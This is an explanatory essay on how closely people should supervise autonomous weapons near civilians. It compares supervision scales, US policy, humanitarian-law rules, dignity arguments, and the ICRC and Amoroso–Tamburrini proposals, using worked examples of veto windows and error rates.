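# How Much Human Supervision Autonomous Systems Need Near Civilians

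## Degrees of human supervision and why civilians change the choice

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a flying munition that can reportedly use onboard software to find, choose and strike a target without a radio link to an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). Unarmed driverless machines, mainly robotaxis, already share streets with pedestrians.

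A supervisor is the person assigned to approve, watch or stop what an autonomous system does. Specialists disagree about how close that supervision should be near civilians. Some want a person to approve every attack on human beings. Others would set the level according to the place, the kind of target and the time available, or leave it to military commanders. Still others would reduce supervision wherever machines make fewer mistakes than people. Governments have not settled the question either, despite discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. In November 2026, a review conference gave the expert group another two years and left open whether any new rules will bind states, the news outlet Anews reported.

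Part of the trouble is vocabulary. Two officials can both promise "human control" and have quite different arrangements in mind.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for degrees of supervision come from control engineering, where a loop is the circuit from a machine's sensors to a controller and back to its moving parts. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) sort machines by where a person stands relative to this loop. With a human in the loop, the machine works for a while, then stops and waits for a person, so a weapon attacks only after someone approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the machine keeps working while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the machine's individual actions.

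The degree of human supervision does not indicate how intelligent a machine is. A land mine has a human out of the loop once a soldier has armed it, though it may contain only a mechanical switch. Supervised weapons are also common. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a human-on-the-loop mode, for attacks on bases and vehicles that arrive too fast for a person to respond to each one.

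The United States Department of Defense uses different words. In Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the dividing line is who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
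- An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator.

Under American policy, operator-supervised weapons are a class of autonomous weapons, even though a person watches over them. Just Security roughly matches the semi-autonomous class to "in the loop" and the operator-supervised class to "on the loop". By elimination, autonomous weapons without a supervisor correspond to "out of the loop".

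The match is only rough, and it fails in a case that matters to civilians. The department counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The operator selects the target, so a person is in the loop at launch. But the operator may be unable to call the missile back once it is in flight, in which case nobody is in the loop if a bus drives into the seeker's view.

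The definition of selection is also unclear in some cases. The department says an operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole type of tank. Just Security describes one such case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a person selected. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so the 2023 wording may change.

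A weapon's class also depends on how its owners choose to run it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the aircraft can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision whenever an Altius has identified a potential target. A change of orders could move the same aircraft from one class to another, and anyone outside the unit would struggle to tell because the hardware would look the same.

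### Finer scales

Three categories are a coarse way to sort so many arrangements, and engineers had a longer list well before the present debate. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people steer underwater vehicles remotely and devised a scale of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it in the form most people now use.

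At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers the person every option, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for the person. It always reports the action afterwards at level 7, but does so only on request at level 8, only when it is programmed to at level 9, and never at level 10. A person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7, since a report that arrives after the action cannot stop it.

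The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted this tradition to weapons and reduced it to five levels. He was then chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign on the issue. His levels run from most to least human control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which of them to attack.
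3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and starts the attack with no human involvement.

Sharkey regards level 1 as the ideal. At that level, the person knows the target area at the time of the attack, can notice what has changed since it was planned, has time to think about likely harm, and can call the attack off quickly. He would accept level 2 if the person deliberates over the options, but he worries about ranked lists because people under pressure tend to pick the top option. He rejects the other three levels. He objects to level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He considers level 4 worse because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects.

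Levels 1, 2 and 3 of Sharkey's scale all have a human in the loop, so the phrase covers both the arrangement he thinks ideal and one he thinks unacceptable. A government that promises to keep a human in the loop has not said which of the two it means. Sharkey gave this as a reason for the scale in *Staying in the loop* (2016), where he argued that levels of supervision make it easier to see who commands a weapon and who is responsible for it.

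His verdicts are one scholar's judgment, and the scale is useful without them. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep the five levels but drop the mention of limited time from the fourth, so that it describes a person who supervises the weapon and can override its choices and abort the attack. Their version puts a supervisor with ten minutes at the same level as one with five seconds, although only the first has time to phone somebody who knows the street.

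### One machine at several levels

All these scales share a weakness when applied to a whole machine. Scharre and Horowitz argue that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. The passenger in a self-driving car, for example, still chooses the destination. A toaster and a mine both run without supervision once switched on, but only the mine causes concern. They note that different writers' levels of autonomy rarely matched, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, dropped levels altogether in 2012.

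Parasuraman and colleagues kept the levels but applied them separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For an armed drone, these correspond roughly to navigating, finding possible targets, selecting one and attacking it, and each can have its own degree of supervision.

Operation Spiderweb combined different degrees of human supervision. In June 2025, Ukraine sent small quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could correct their flight path after losing the pilot's radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard image recognition, and detonate on impact. Navigation could thus run without human control, people and software shared the search for targets, and people made the final selection. Calling the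 whole operation "autonomous" or "human-controlled" would misdescribe at least one of these tasks.

Target selection and attack matter most to nearby civilians, but the functions that come before them limit what a human supervisor can do later. If the software searching the video marks a man with a rifle but not the family behind him, the supervisor may approve the attack without knowing the family is there.

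In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that "human in the loop" has become a phrase for reassuring people, much as companies use "greenwashing" to look environmentally friendly. They say the phrase conflates being in an information loop, where a person learns what is happening, with being in a control loop, where a person can change it. Someone kept "in the loop" by a colleague usually expects to be informed but not to act. Sharkey similarly complains in ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* that, for weapons, "in the loop" could mean no more than pressing a button to start an attack or programming a weapon for its mission.

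Wilson and colleagues write mainly about civilian decision software, which they argue contains no loop at all because its decisions do not normally flow back to where the data came from. That argument applies poorly to a drone on a radio link, which sends pictures to its operator and receives commands back. It applies much better to decision-support systems, which propose targets and leave the decision to a person, because the proposal may reach an officer who has no contact with the place where the bomb will fall. Wilson and colleagues advise asking who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any effect, and this advice applies to both kinds of system.

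### What the law asks for near civilians

Whether human intervention has any effect matters most where a mistake would kill a civilian. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons, and three of its rules are the most important near civilians. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules more fully than any other treaty.

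**Distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to target only combatants and military objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

**Proportionality** accepts that an attack on a lawful target may also harm civilians, but forbids the attack if the attacker should expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no agreed formula for comparing the two, so a commander has to weigh them in the circumstances of the particular attack.

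Under the rule of **precautions in attack**, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means and methods that limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The duty to cancel matters for supervision because it presupposes that an attack can still be stopped after it has begun. If no person can stop it, either the weapon has to detect any change that would require cancelling the attack, or the commander has to be confident beforehand that no such change will occur. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may also not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explains. This makes it hard to weigh the harm to bystanders, as proportionality requires.

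Each of these duties is harder in a populated area, meaning any place where civilians are present or likely to be. Few civilian objects look like a warship on the open sea, but a pickup truck in a market town may carry fighters or vegetables, and the fighters may live above a shop. Sharkey gives two examples of how a partial view can mislead. In one, farm workers loading muckrakes onto a truck appear to be loading rifles. In the other, a man firing a gun turns out to be shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. A sharper camera would help identify the muckrakes, but in the second case someone has to look beyond the man to see the wolf.

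Conditions in towns also change quickly. A street that was empty when an officer approved a strike can fill within a minute when a school lets out, and the approval is then based on outdated information. Walls, awnings and parked lorries also hide people from overhead cameras, so footage that shows nobody is weak evidence that the street is empty.

This is not enough to justify closer supervision, because the same wall blocks the view of a supervisor who watches through the drone's own camera. A supervisor helps if they know something the camera cannot show, such as the school's hours, or if they can make the weapon wait. But there may be little time to wait, as a simple calculation shows.

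### Eight seconds

Suppose a drone is flying towards a town at 30 metres a second when its software recognises an object 300 metres away as a possible target. The drone will reach the object in 10 seconds.

The supervisor does not get all ten. The picture has to travel to the supervisor's screen and the command has to travel back, and here the two journeys together take two seconds. That leaves a veto window of 8 seconds, the time between learning what the system will do and the moment when nobody can stop it any longer. In general:

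veto window = (recognition distance ÷ speed) − link delay

In those 8 seconds, the supervisor has to notice the alert, understand the picture, decide, and press the control. Their options depend on the level of supervision. The table applies Sharkey's five levels to this drone.

| Level | What the supervisor can do in the 8 seconds | What happens if the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Person deliberates first | Check that the scene still fits the decision already made, and abort if it does not | The drone strikes the target that the person chose |
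| 2. Person chooses from a list | Compare the objects on the list and pick one or none | No attack |
| 3. Person approves one target | Say yes or no to the program's choice | No attack |
| 4. Person can veto | Stop the attack | The drone attacks |
| 5. No human involvement | Nothing | The drone attacks |

At levels 3 and 4, the supervisor may have the same screen, the same picture and the same 8 seconds. The levels differ in what happens if the supervisor is unsure, looks away or loses the radio link. In those cases, a level 3 drone holds its fire, while a level 4 drone attacks unless its makers have programmed it to break off when the link fails. The Protocol's rule about doubt favours sparing the person in the picture, and Sharkey objects that level 4 undermines presumptions of this kind, because an undecided supervisor lets the attack proceed.

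At levels 2 and 3, the 8 seconds need not be a hard limit. A drone that requires approval can circle while the supervisor studies the picture or asks a colleague. The delay creates a military risk, since the target may escape or somebody may shoot the drone down. At level 4, a supervisor's delay endangers the civilian instead.

The veto window depends heavily on distance, speed and the number of drones per supervisor. If a building hides the object until the drone is 90 metres away, the flight time falls to 3 seconds and the veto window to 1. At 60 metres there is no window, so the human is out of the loop for that attack, even if the system's owners describe it as having a human on the loop. Slowing the drone to 15 metres a second over the original 300 metres gives 20 seconds of flight and a window of 18. If one supervisor watches four drones and all four raise an alert together, the original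 8-second window leaves 2 seconds for each. Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems under a single human operator, so how many alerts one person can handle is a practical question.

Even a supervisor with perfect reflexes cannot respond to anything that happens in the last two seconds of the flight, because the link delay takes up that time. A child who runs out of a doorway at 5 metres a second covers 10 metres in those two seconds, enough to cross a narrow street.

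Eight seconds may be enough to spot a red cross on the roof of a van, but they are hardly enough to estimate how many people are inside the house behind it and weigh them against the value of the target. Sharkey expects people under such pressure to fall back on fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and fills gaps with a plausible story. His example of the errors that follow from demanding fast vetoes is from the Iraq war, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

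At level 5 the arithmetic no longer applies, because no one is waiting for the picture. People make all of their decisions before the launch: which area the drone may search, for how long, at what hour, and what kinds of object it may attack. Those decisions may be enough to keep civilians out of the drone's path in a desert, but over a town the people making them have to anticipate everything that civilians might do until the drone comes down.

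## The view that a person must approve every attack on people

A loose alliance of campaigners, legal scholars and clergy wants a person to decide on each attack on people just before it happens, rather than let commanders rely on such forecasts. Many of them would want this even if the forecasts were good.

Their best-known organisation is Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch helped to found it in 2013. At the launch, Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's work on arms, said that a human should always be "in-the-loop" for battlefield decisions, according to RTTNews' *Global Campaign To Stop "Killer Robots" Launched*. By October 2025 the coalition had over 270 member organisations in more than 70 countries, according to its statement to a committee of the UN General Assembly (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

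### One position, several demands

The campaign's demand has become more specific since Goose spoke. Stop Killer Robots now wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest, Anews reports. Meaningful human control means that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to decide its effects themselves. Both bans also appear in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a response to draft rules from the expert group in Geneva. The organisation complained that the draft's prohibitions mostly repeated existing law. It would accept "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as the term for the control it wants.

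The ban on targeting people comes close to requiring a person to approve every attack on people, although neither ban contains the words "approve every attack". Under a treaty that forbids autonomous weapons to target people, a weapon must wait for a person to act before it attacks a human being. A drone could legally circle until somebody approved a strike, but it could not give its supervisor eight seconds to object and then strike, because that strike would need no human action.

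The old slogan and the new proposal treat attacks on objects differently. Goose's rule covers all battlefield decisions, so a Harpy drone would need approval before it dived at a radar. Under the present proposal, a weapon that targets only radars or tanks falls outside the ban on targeting people, and it remains legal if humans can meaningfully control it and it obeys the other restrictions. That leaves many people exposed, because a radar has a crew and, in a town, people living nearby. Patriot batteries killed three airmen in the Iraq war, though they were built to hit aircraft and missiles.

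The Holy See, the governing body of the Catholic Church, does not distinguish between attacks on people and attacks on objects. In a statement at the UN, the Holy See (2025) supported a binding treaty against all lethal autonomous weapons. *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (Altieri, 2026) reports that its representative later asked for an immediate moratorium on developing and using them. He argued that these weapons lower the threshold for going to war.

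Yet the popes have described the human role in looser terms than approval. In his encyclical of May 2026, Leo XIV wrote that the decision to use lethal force "must remain under effective, self-aware and responsible human control", according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). That October he called for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight", in the translation in UNN's *Machines are tools*. A supervisor with a good view and plenty of time to veto an attack might satisfy that wording without having to approve each one.

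Human Rights Watch has extended its concern to weapons that wait for human approval. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, including software that only suggests targets to an officer. The moratorium would last until states could ensure, among other things, that such systems work at a speed and scale their users can mentally handle. The fear is that officers who approve too many suggestions too quickly are no longer making the decisions themselves.

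Scholars who share the position also disagree about how much human involvement is enough. According to Shany and Shereshevsky's *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, held that the right to life requires deliberate human decisions about the use of weapons. Shany and Shereshevsky, both law professors, require less and accept a human either in the loop or on it, provided the operator can intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. The eight-second drone would meet this standard, although it would not meet the campaign's.

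### Dignity

Most holders of the position appeal to human dignity, the worth that every person has and that others must respect whatever that person has done. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who kills another person justifiably has to understand that the act ends a human life, and to have reasons weighty enough for it.
2. A machine understands nothing of the kind. It compares sensor readings with a stored description and fires when they match.
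3. A person who dies this way has died as an object that fitted a description.
4. This wrongs the person even if the law allowed the attack and the machine made no mistake, so better sensors cannot put it right.

Stop Killer Robots condemns any military tool that "reduces a person to a data point for killing". Pope Leo similarly warned that someone on a target list could become a mere data entry, according to UA.News' *Pope Leo XIV urges human control over AI weapons and borders*. The Holy See's ambassador in Geneva argued in 2021 that nobody can program moral judgment into a machine, according to Catholic News Agency. Heyns wrote that a person attacked by an autonomous weapon has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

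Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, made a more legal version of the argument, which Shany and Shereshevsky quote. He held that human judgment is part of what makes a system of justice, so "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." On this view, a correct result does not make up for the lack of human judgment.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity separates an autonomous drone from an artillery shell. A shell does not understand what a life is either. Its crew may fire at map coordinates from 20 kilometres away without seeing anyone, and the person being shelled has no more chance to plead than someone under a drone. Stop Killer Robots does not campaign to abolish artillery, but if a death is undignified because the thing that causes it understands nothing, then gunners have been violating dignity for centuries.

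Shany and Shereshevsky add that people program and deploy autonomous weapons, and it is not obvious how the decision to do so differs morally from a frontline soldier's decision to fire. The difference is especially unclear if the soldier is firing at coordinates sent by a distant headquarters that may itself rely on AI.

Defenders can reply that a shell carries out the decision of an officer who chose that building at that hour because of who or what was in it. An autonomous weapon selects its target after the last human decision, so it can kill someone nobody decided to kill. This is a good answer, but it changes the argument. The objection now depends on whether a person made a decision about this target, rather than on the machine's lack of understanding, which the shell shares. That is closer to Asaro's version than to the image of the data point.

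The revised argument also implies that some artillery fire is wrong, because gunners who shell a whole field to keep the enemy out of it have not made a decision about any particular person. A defender of the argument can accept this and say that such barrages are wrong near civilians too. Land mines are more like autonomous weapons than artillery is, since a mine's victim is also determined after the soldier has left, and the Holy See mentions the two together. But the Holy See objects to mines mainly because anyone can set them off, including civilians. That objection is about the harm mines do, and it might not apply to an accurate autonomous weapon.

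The dignity argument covers fewer civilian deaths than it first appears to. It applies fully to a farmer whom the software mistakes for a fighter, because the weapon selected him as a target. It barely applies to a family killed by the blast from a strike on the flat next door, because the weapon did not select them, and a person approving the strike would not have selected them either.

### The freedom not to shoot

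Shany and Shereshevsky try to make a case against autonomous weapons that would hold however much the machines improved. They grant for the sake of argument that such weapons may follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. But these laws, they argue, permit soldiers to kill legitimate targets without ever obliging them to, so a soldier with an enemy in his sights may let him go. A machine that attacks whatever its rules allow cannot make that choice, and an army that relied on such machines could end up always using all the force the law permits against every lawful target.

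George Orwell described seeing a half-dressed man jump out of the enemy trench during the Spanish Civil War and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but he did not fire, partly because of the trousers. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed. The philosopher Michael Walzer retold this and similar stories in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and Shany and Shereshevsky build on them. The law did not protect the running man, so a weapon that obeyed it perfectly could have shot him.

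Heyns had made a related point about attacks that are lawful but awful. He thought autonomous weapons would kill people whom human restraint now saves. Shany and Shereshevsky agree, but they emphasize choice rather than kindness, so their argument applies even to a soldier who spares someone on a whim. They argue that people need to feel that their lives are not scripted, and that this feeling is part of dignity. In their view, a soldier who can still refuse to pull the trigger remains an agent and the target can hope, but neither has reason to believe that anything else could happen once a machine takes over.

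Discretion also permits cruelty, because people can act out of anger, fear and revenge as well as mercy. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, insists that anyone who counts the soldiers who showed mercy must also count those who deliberately killed civilians. The totals would be hard to compare, because a massacre may lead to an investigation, while a soldier's decision not to shoot seldom leaves a record.

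Shany and Shereshevsky can say that no such count would refute their argument, because it depends on choice. This reply is weaker than it sounds, since cruelty is also a choice, and a villager facing a vengeful platoon gets little comfort from knowing that the soldiers could still spare him. They concede that other considerations could override their argument, particularly if machines reduced suffering dramatically. They claim that an army should need a much stronger case before it replaces people, but they do not say how many lives the machines would have to save.

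The objection that people can be cruel has less force against a supervisor than against a soldier with a rifle. If software proposes targets and a person can only approve or refuse each one, the person cannot add to the attacks the machine would have made alone. Even a cruel supervisor can only approve them all, while a merciful one can spare someone. This advantage disappears if the supervisor can also add targets or loosen the software's rules. Mercy can also lead to deaths if a fighter who is spared goes on to kill someone.

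Engineers might instead try to build restraint into the machine. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their case would be weaker if a weapon sometimes held its fire when the law allowed it to shoot. They see few signs that any state plans to build one, and they point out that a machine trained to imitate soldiers might pick up their hatred and panic along with their restraint. Programmers would also have to foresee the situations that call for restraint. They could tell a drone to spare a man who is holding up his trousers, as George Orwell did in the Spanish Civil War, but they probably wouldn't think of that rule without knowing the story.

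Since soldiers may never aim at civilians, most stories about mercy concern enemy fighters. A supervisor's discretion protects civilians when the law permits their deaths as a side effect of an attack. For example, a strike on a senior commander might be proportionate even though it will probably kill two of his neighbours. A supervisor can accept that the strike is legal and still refuse to approve it.

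Supporters of this view differ on how much supervision it requires. Shany and Shereshevsky care about whether a person is formally able to refuse, however strong the pressure to agree. They note that courts hold soldiers responsible for crimes committed under heavy pressure from officers and comrades, which presupposes that those soldiers could have refused. Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend their objection to decision-support software, because officers can still reject its advice, even if they usually defer to it. Human Rights Watch wants the decision-maker to have the training, information and time to exercise judgment. A tired officer approving his eightieth target of the night is still formally free to refuse, but he is unlikely to notice civilians near the target.

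### Judging this attack

The remaining argument is about proportionality. Human Rights Watch describes weighing civilian harm against military advantage as a qualitative judgment that depends on context. Software draws statistical inferences from data, and data from one war may be a poor guide to another. If an inference is wrong, an officer may not be able to tell from the screen. Human Rights Watch makes this argument about software that advises officers, and it deals with autonomous weapons separately. But if bad advice can keep an officer from making the judgment, the problem is worse for a weapon that operates without an officer, because no person makes the judgment.

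The military side of the comparison is particularly hard to judge from the air. For example, a truck full of ammunition parked beside a block of flats is a valuable target at dawn if an enemy battalion needs the shells for an attack at eight. If the battalion surrenders at seven, destroying the truck achieves very little, and a strike that was proportionate at dawn has become excessive. The truck still looks the same on the drone's camera, and the same people are asleep in the flats. A person at headquarters may know about the surrender, but the drone will have that information only if somebody has arranged to send it.

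Critics answer that commanders can judge proportionality before launch, as they already do for missiles that nobody can recall. For example, a commander could confine a drone to a warehouse district between two and four in the morning and estimate the risk to civilians for the whole mission. Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, argues that the laws of war do not require direct human control over weapons, and Shany and Shereshevsky do not rule out that machines could weigh proportionality more accurately than people.

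Such an estimate can be accurate for a whole mission but wrong for a single attack within it. Suppose the commander allows the drone to destroy five military trucks and expects one bystander to die for each, which she considers acceptable. Four of the trucks have nobody near them, and the fifth is next to a queue of five people. The total is still five deaths for five trucks, as she forecast, but anyone judging the fifth strike by itself would weigh five lives against one truck and might well call it off. Much therefore depends on whether the law should treat the mission as one attack or as five.

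A commander could also program the drone to hold its fire when it detects more than one person near a truck. That would save the people in the queue if the drone could detect and count them. It would not help with the surrendered battalion or any other situation the commander had not foreseen. Judgment before launch therefore works best when little can change during the mission. This is why Human Rights Watch also wants the draft rules to require effects that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for them.

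Existing law does not settle the dispute in the campaigners' favour. Shany and Shereshevsky find no rule of humanitarian law that expressly requires meaningful human control. Lawyers could try to derive one from the general principle of humanity, but military lawyers could then interpret the opposing principle of military necessity just as broadly. Shany and Shereshevsky find human rights law more promising because it protects dignity directly. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, whose members then included Heyns and Shany, said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons until they have established that their use respects the right to life. The committee called the questions difficult and left them open. Most human rights also allow for competing considerations, so a state could still argue that a more accurate weapon justifies less control. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer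 states to write a new rule.

One practical objection is that war leaves no time for a fresh judgment before every attack. Armies are deliberately reducing the time available. In 2025 British forces tested Project ASGARD in Estonia, a digital targeting system that was meant to cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch replies that an attacker who chooses a faster method cannot use the lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. If eight seconds is too little time to consider the people in a house behind a target van, the drone has to slow down, circle or leave, even if the van gets away.

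## The view that place, target and time should set the level

A number of lawyers, roboticists and governments reject a single level of supervision for all weapons. They would let the level depend on what a weapon attacks, where it operates, and how long it runs by itself. They came to this view through cases such as a battery that protects a town from rockets. The battery cannot gain time by slowing down, circling or leaving, so if its crew takes too long to decide, a rocket can hit a house. Supporters agree that the presence of civilians should usually mean closer supervision, but they disagree about how much freedom a weapon may have when no civilians are near.

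### The Red Cross proposal

The best-known version comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war. Its paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* proposes two tiers of rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot adequately foresee or control. The second would allow other autonomous weapons but limit their types of target, the area they cover, how long they run, the scale of their use, and the situations in which armies use them. "Situations" is vague, but when the ICRC set out its position in 2021, it gave the example of using such weapons only where there are no civilians.

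In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended that autonomous weapons attack only military objectives "by nature". The laws of war also recognise objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, while a school becomes a lawful target when soldiers are using it as a barracks. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could attack the tank but not the school or a pickup truck that may be carrying fighters or vegetables. A person could still order an attack on the school or the pickup, so people would still have to decide the hardest cases.

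This limit on targets does nothing for a family living next to a parked tank. It also fails if the software mistakes a delivery van for an army truck. Limits on area and time reduce both risks, and a rough calculation shows by how much for the second. Suppose a group of drones hunting for army trucks sees every vehicle in its search area, and the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a target. Then:

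expected mistakes = new civilian vehicles per km² per minute × area × minutes × error rate

| Search | New civilian vehicles per km² per minute | Civilian vehicles seen | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, 1 km² for 10 minutes | 4 | 40 | 0.004 |
| Town, 25 km² for 3 hours | 4 | 18,000 | 1.8 |
| Desert, 25 km² for 3 hours | 0.001 | 4.5 | 0.00045 |

The number of mistakes is proportional to area multiplied by time, so the long search of the town leads to 450 times as many as the short one. The same long search in the desert leads to about a ninth as many mistakes as ten minutes over one square kilometre of town. A limit on scale, by contrast, caps the harm. If the drones carry one warhead between them, they cannot attack two vans, however heavy the traffic.

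The calculation requires a known error rate. Nobody knows the error rate of an unpredictable weapon, so a commander cannot tell whether a ten-minute limit is cautious or reckless. That is a good reason for the ICRC to seek a ban on such weapons instead of limits on their use. States would still have to decide how well they must know an error rate before a weapon counts as predictable, and a rate measured in one town may not hold in the next.

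### A strict default with listed exceptions

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, propose a stricter default than the ICRC, which would permit autonomous attacks on objects within limits. They would require a person to choose every target unless states have agreed on an exception. Their default is therefore level 1 or 2 of Sharkey's scale, at which a person either deliberates about the target from the start or picks it from a list.

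Each exception would take the form of an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part gives the lowest level of supervision that states would accept. They suggest the following starting points:

| If the weapon… | Then the lowest acceptable level is… |
|---|---|
| Attacks a target that people identified and mapped before the mission | 3: a person approves the attack |
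| Looks for targets where there are no civilians, such as the high seas or a desert | 3: a person approves the attack |
| Only defends people against incoming shells and rockets | 4: a person can veto the attack |
| Loiters, learns or operates in a swarm | Normally 1 or 2, because its behaviour is harder to predict |

Level 3 is enough for a bridge that planners chose as a target last week, because people have already made the main decision. The supervisor only has to check whether anything has changed, such as a line of refugees starting to cross. Amoroso and Tamburrini later added a practical reason for this exception in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), noting that a poor radio link may not carry enough information for a person to choose among targets, though it may carry enough to approve one.

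Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5, at which nobody can intervene after launch, unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a person has in effect chosen each target. If an officer fires a salvo of guided missiles at a particular column of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, they treat the officer as having chosen the targets. They do not treat the operator of a British Brimstone missile this way when the missile searches a "kill box", an area marked by the operator, and attacks what it finds there. The operator may be sure that the box contains enemy vehicles, but the missile selects which ones to hit.

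An early version of the Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile could only find targets by itself, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the air force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser. The new version kept the old mode as well, so crews could use the same missile at different levels of supervision. This is evidence that an air force can tighten supervision during a war when its own rules require it. It is weaker evidence for a treaty, because the British government wrote those rules and could have changed them.

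The two proposals can lead to very different results. A Harpy drone attacks radars, which are military by nature, so the ICRC's approach could allow it to find and attack them without human approval inside a small enough area for a short enough time. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a newer model, the Harpy NG, can patrol its area for several hours, during which civilians may enter, so they would normally want a person to choose its targets. The proposals are much closer on attacks against people. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to approve each such attack, even in an empty desert, because somebody has to notice if a soldier is wounded or surrendering. Their reasons include human dignity as well as safety.

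Another of their conditions, applied strictly, would have excluded most weapons based on machine learning from every exception, wherever the weapons operated. They want weapons to present information in a form that people can understand and to explain why they propose an attack, and they held that any weapon that fails this test is incompatible with meaningful human control. They conceded in 2019 that neural networks mostly could not meet it.

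Enforcement is also difficult, because an attack may leave the same wreckage whether or not the weapon waited for approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states tell one another which weapons they are exempting and why. They also endorse a proposal that armies keep records of every engagement and hand them over to an international body if there are grounds for suspicion. Armies are unlikely to welcome this, since the records would reveal how their weapons find targets.

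### Guns and missiles over cities

The exception for defensive weapons is the most permissive on the list. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend it by quoting the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which describes such systems as repeating a small set of actions from a fixed base, in predictable and uncluttered surroundings with very little risk to civilians, while people watch them constantly. This description fits a gun on a warship well, but not one in the middle of Baghdad.

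The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In the mid-2000s the United States Army mounted a version on trailers and used it in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar bombs, including those aimed at Baghdad's Green Zone, the walled district that housed the government and foreign embassies. Israel has used Iron Dome since 2011 to fire guided missiles at rockets heading for its towns.

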